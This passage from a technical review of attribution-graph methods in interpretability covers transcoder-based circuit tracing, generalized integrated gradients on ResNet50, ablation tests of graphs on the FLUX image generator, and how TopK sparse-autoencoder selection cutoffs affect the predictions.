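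Fifty per cent is too low for explaining a particular output, so they build a separate local replacement model for each prompt. This model adds the transcoder's error back as a constant at every layer and token, and it fixes the attention weights and normalisation denominators at their values on that prompt. This construction guarantees that the local model's output matches the original model's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models compute the output in the same way.

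With these parts fixed, the pre-activation of each feature (its value before the threshold) is a linear function of the earlier features' activations. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the direct paths from $s$ to $t$, through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. Paths through other features don't count. If $s$ has activation 3, and each unit of it adds 2 to $t$ through the residual stream and subtracts 0.5 through an attention head, the edge is $3 \times 1.5 = 4.5$. This is gradient × activation with the pre-activation as the target. IG from zero would give the same number, since the function is linear.

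The graph also has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the output logits and the transcoder's errors. Apart from biases, the edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation. Error nodes have no incoming edges, because the method can't explain where the errors come from.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning keeps the nodes and edges with the most direct or indirect influence on the output. By default, it removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Researchers then group similar features by hand, because none of the automatic clustering methods Ameisen and colleagues tried was good enough.

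One of the prompts Ameisen and colleagues studied was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features that promote each initial, and then through features that promote "DAG" as a whole. "National" has almost no influence. They suspect that it works mainly by changing where the model attends, an effect the graph leaves out.

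These edges apply to only one prompt. The part of $w_{s \to t}$ that runs through the residual stream is the same on every prompt, but many of the largest such weights connect features that are never active together. Weighting them by how often the two features are active together gives more readable connections, but the ranking then depends heavily on those frequencies.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced an open-source library that builds attribution graphs for models with downloadable weights. 

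### Links between concepts in an image classifier

Generalized integrated gradients (GIG) keeps the original layers and integrates through them. Kim, Han and colleagues (2024) applied it to ResNet50 in *Decompose the Model*. They took one activation vector per layer from each of 50,000 ImageNet images, clustered the vectors, and used the cluster centres as concepts. They then wrote each activation vector as a sparse combination of concepts, where $u_{pq}$ is the amount of concept $q$ at position $p$.

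To attribute a concept $t$ in a later layer, GIG scales all the amounts in the source layer from zero to their actual values:

$$\text{GIG}(q \to t) = \sum_p u_{pq} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial}{\partial u_{pq}} \sum_i w_i(\alpha) \cdot \bar{v}_t \, d\alpha$$

Here $w_i(\alpha)$ is the activation vector at position $i$ of the target layer, and $\bar{v}_t$ is the unit vector in the target concept's direction. This is IG with a zero baseline, where the source is a set of concept amounts and the target is a projection summed over positions.

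A GIG score includes every route between the two layers, while an edge in a circuit-tracing graph leaves out routes through other features. GIG scores for different pairs of layers therefore overlap and shouldn't be added up.

Kim and colleagues tested GIG on 20 images by removing source concepts in order of their scores. The target concept fell faster than when they removed source concepts in random order. Random order is a weak baseline, since ranking concepts by their amounts alone might also beat it. The test also measured the target concept at the position with the largest projection, whereas GIG attributes the sum over all positions.

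Two years later, the same group made a stronger comparison in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026), ranking concepts with IG and several other methods, including gradient × input and DeepLIFT. The target this time was a cosine similarity, weighted by how much of the concept each position contained. Across 100 images, IG's ranking made the target fall most steeply when concepts were deleted and rise fastest when they were inserted. Deleting a concept meant setting its amount to zero, which is also IG's baseline, and this match may explain part of IG's lead.

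Their framework also pairs each activation vector with the input region that drives it, because a feature can be most active somewhere else. In an image transformer, one SAE feature they labelled "despair" was strongest on an irrelevant background patch, but AttnLRP, the method they used for this step, attributed it to spilled pills. When they inserted patches into a blank image in order of attribution, the feature's activation generally recovered faster than when they inserted the most active patches first. AttnLRP did best on this test, with IG close behind. Both the network and the target differ from the ResNet50 comparison, so it is unclear which difference changed which method did best.

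### Testing links in the original model

The edges of a graph describe the replacement model, so a convincing test has to intervene on the original model. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) ran such a test in *DifFRACT* on FLUX.1[schnell], which turns noise into an image in four denoising steps. The model processes text and image tokens in separate streams that exchange information through attention. Mazur et al. trained a transcoder for each stream in the first 16 blocks, and each graph explains one feature at one position and one denoising step.

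Mazur and colleagues tested 86 graphs. From each, they took the 30 features with the most total influence on other features. They ablated each one in the original model, at its own position, and measured the change in the pre-activations of the other 29. This gave 870 ordered pairs per graph to compare with the graph's predictions.

To predict an influence, they took the absolute values of the edges into each feature, scaled them to add up to 1, multiplied them along each path and summed the products over all paths. The table gives the correlations between predicted influence and the size of the measured change.

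| Target feature | Graphs | Rank correlation, mean | Rank correlation, range | Linear correlation, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image stream | 51 | 0.68 | 0.35–0.90 | 0.77 |
| Text stream | 35 | 0.55 | 0.32–0.73 | 0.74 |

Mazur and colleagues compare the 0.68 with a mean of 0.72 that Ameisen and colleagues report for a language model. The comparison is rough because the two ablation tests are related but not identical. On two other image generators, FLUX.1[dev] and SD3.5-medium, the median rank correlations were 0.64 and 0.57, compared with 0.69 for image targets in the original study.

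The linear correlation is higher because a few strong links dominate it, and the graphs predict those well. Among weaker links with similar predicted influence, the measured effects could differ by a factor of ten or more, so the order of the weak links in a graph is not very reliable. The test also can't reveal important features that a graph missed, since all 30 features tested came from the graph.

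Using absolute values hides cancellation. Suppose feature A adds 3 to the target directly. A also supplies 3 of the 4 units that activate feature B, and B subtracts 4 from the target. The predicted influence of A is $\frac{3}{7} + \frac{3}{4} \times \frac{4}{7} = \frac{6}{7}$, which is very high. But ablating A removes the 3 it adds and shrinks B's subtraction from 4 to 1, so the target doesn't change.

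Ameisen and colleagues do examine direction in their case studies. They reversed the sign of groups of features and checked whether later features and the output changed as the graph suggested. For the prompt "36+59=", reversing the features for a first number ending in 6 disrupted the path that computes the last digit but left the path for the sum's rough size mostly intact. Claude 3.5 Haiku then answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the ones place. But reversing the features for the 9 in 59 gave 91, not the 92 expected by the same reasoning.

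These interventions kept attention patterns fixed, as the graph does, so they couldn't detect effects that come from changes in attention. In the acronym example, Ameisen and colleagues also chose, for each group, the range of layers that had the largest effect on the output, which makes the effects look bigger than a range fixed in advance would.

A graph should also be more useful for choosing features than a method that takes less computation. FLUX often draws a stop sign red when the prompt asks for a white one. Mazur and colleagues suppressed FLUX's feature for red together with three companion features, on eight prompts with 30 random seeds each.

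| Choice of companions | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| From the attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The difference in requested colour between the last two rows could be due to chance. The human annotator found fewer destroyed objects with the graph's companions, but that gap shrank to 2.5 points and was no longer significant when a vision-language model labelled the same images. The graph's advantage was clearer on FLUX.1[dev], where the same vision-language model labelled the images. Among images that were red without the intervention, the requested colour appeared in 81.9% with the graph's companions and 62.7% with the co-active ones.

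### Features just below the cutoff

An attribution graph normally includes only the features that are active before an intervention. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, examined what this leaves out for TopK SAEs. These SAEs give every feature a score, keep the $k$ highest positive scores as activations and set the rest to zero.

Suppose $k = 2$ and three features score 5, 3 and 2.9. An intervention lowers the second score to 2.8, so the second feature's activation drops from 3 to 0 and the third's rises from 0 to 2.9. A standard attribution graph keeps the original selection, so it predicts only that the second feature's activation falls by 0.2.

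Such changes are common. On five public pairs of SAEs for small Pythia language models, zeroing one feature changed which features were selected at the next layer in 74–89% of cases. In those cases, the features that entered or left the selection accounted for 73–84% of the squared change in activations.

Li proposes a margin graph, which predicts every feature's new score, including those of unselected features, and then selects the top $k$ again. The table shows the median error after zeroing one feature, as a fraction of the true change, so predicting no change would give an error of 1.

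| SAEs | Original selection kept | Features selected again |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layers 3 to 4, TopK | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| Pythia-160M, layers 6 to 7, TopK | 0.774 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-70M (deduplicated), layers 3 to 4, ReLU | 0.075 | 0.022 |

The standard graph does well on the ReLU SAEs because their activations rise gradually from zero. Mazur and colleagues' transcoders also use ReLU, so they should have less of this problem. Ameisen and colleagues' features jump at a threshold, but Li didn't test that type. Rerunning the layer is also faster than computing the margin graph. For 48 interventions on an A100 graphics processor, rerunning the layer took 2.9 milliseconds and predicting the results with the graph took 10.3.

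The cutoff matters most when comparing graphs. Li trained SAEs from different random seeds and translated between their graphs by writing each feature vector of one SAE as a sparse combination of the other's. The translation recovered 85% of the first graph when the second kept all its features, but only 47% when the second kept just its selected ones. Adding back the 10% of unselected features nearest the cutoff reversed 73% of this drop, while adding back a random 10% reversed 11%.

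Two graphs can therefore list different features even though the connections behind them largely agree, and counting shared nodes would understate that agreement. Before treating a feature as absent from one graph, researchers should check whether it scored just below the cutoff.

### Three sources of error

When a graph wrongly predicts the effect of an intervention, the error can come from the attribution formula, the sparse replacement or the components held fixed, and each needs a different fix.

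More computation can reduce the formula's error. The margin graph uses a single gradient, so its error grows with the size of the edit. On the SAEs that Li trained, the error rose from 0.287 for two ablated features to 0.458 for 16. Using IG and then selecting features again kept it below 0.005 in both cases.

A better attribution formula can't recover what the sparse features leave out. In Mazur and colleagues' pruned graphs, features account for 84% of the explained quantity when the target is in the text stream, but only 46% when it is in the image stream, where error nodes account for another 30%. Image classifiers have the same problem. Kim and colleagues' 2026 framework represents ResNet50's activations with clustered concepts, and they report that the part left out was 37–69% as long as the activations. For an SAE, the figure was 125–190% in the layers they list from the first three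 stages, which is worse than replacing the activations with zeros.

The reconstruction error can also change during an intervention, although a graph treats it as constant. Li inserted each graph's predicted activations into Pythia-70M and measured the model's preference for the correct verb form. The margin graph had an average error of 0.285 logits, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. Li's test held the reconstruction error at its old value, but when one SAE feature replaces another, that error also shifts and cancels much of the resulting jump in the reconstruction. The margin graph was thus worse at predicting the model's output, although it was better at predicting the SAE's features.

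Holding attention weights fixed causes a separate error. Suppose a token carries a feature worth 4 and other information worth 6, and a later head gives the token a weight of 0.5, so the head receives 5. With the weight fixed, ablating the feature leaves $0.5 \times 6 = 3$, a drop of 2. But if the feature also caused the head to attend to the token, the weight might fall to 0.1. The head would then receive 0.6, a drop of 4.4. Even a perfect transcoder would still predict a drop of 2, because the calculation holds the weight at 0.5.

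Running the same ablation in three settings would separate these errors:

1. In the local replacement model, a mismatch with the graph's prediction comes from the formula, including any dropped signs or changes in which features are active.
2. In the original model with attention and normalisation held fixed, any additional mismatch comes from the sparse replacement.
3. In the original model with nothing held fixed, whatever mismatch is added comes from attention and normalisation.

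Ameisen and colleagues' interventions are close to the second setting, and Mazur and colleagues' ablations use the third. Their correlations therefore combine all three errors. If most of the mismatch appeared only in the third setting, training a larger transcoder would do little to improve the graph.
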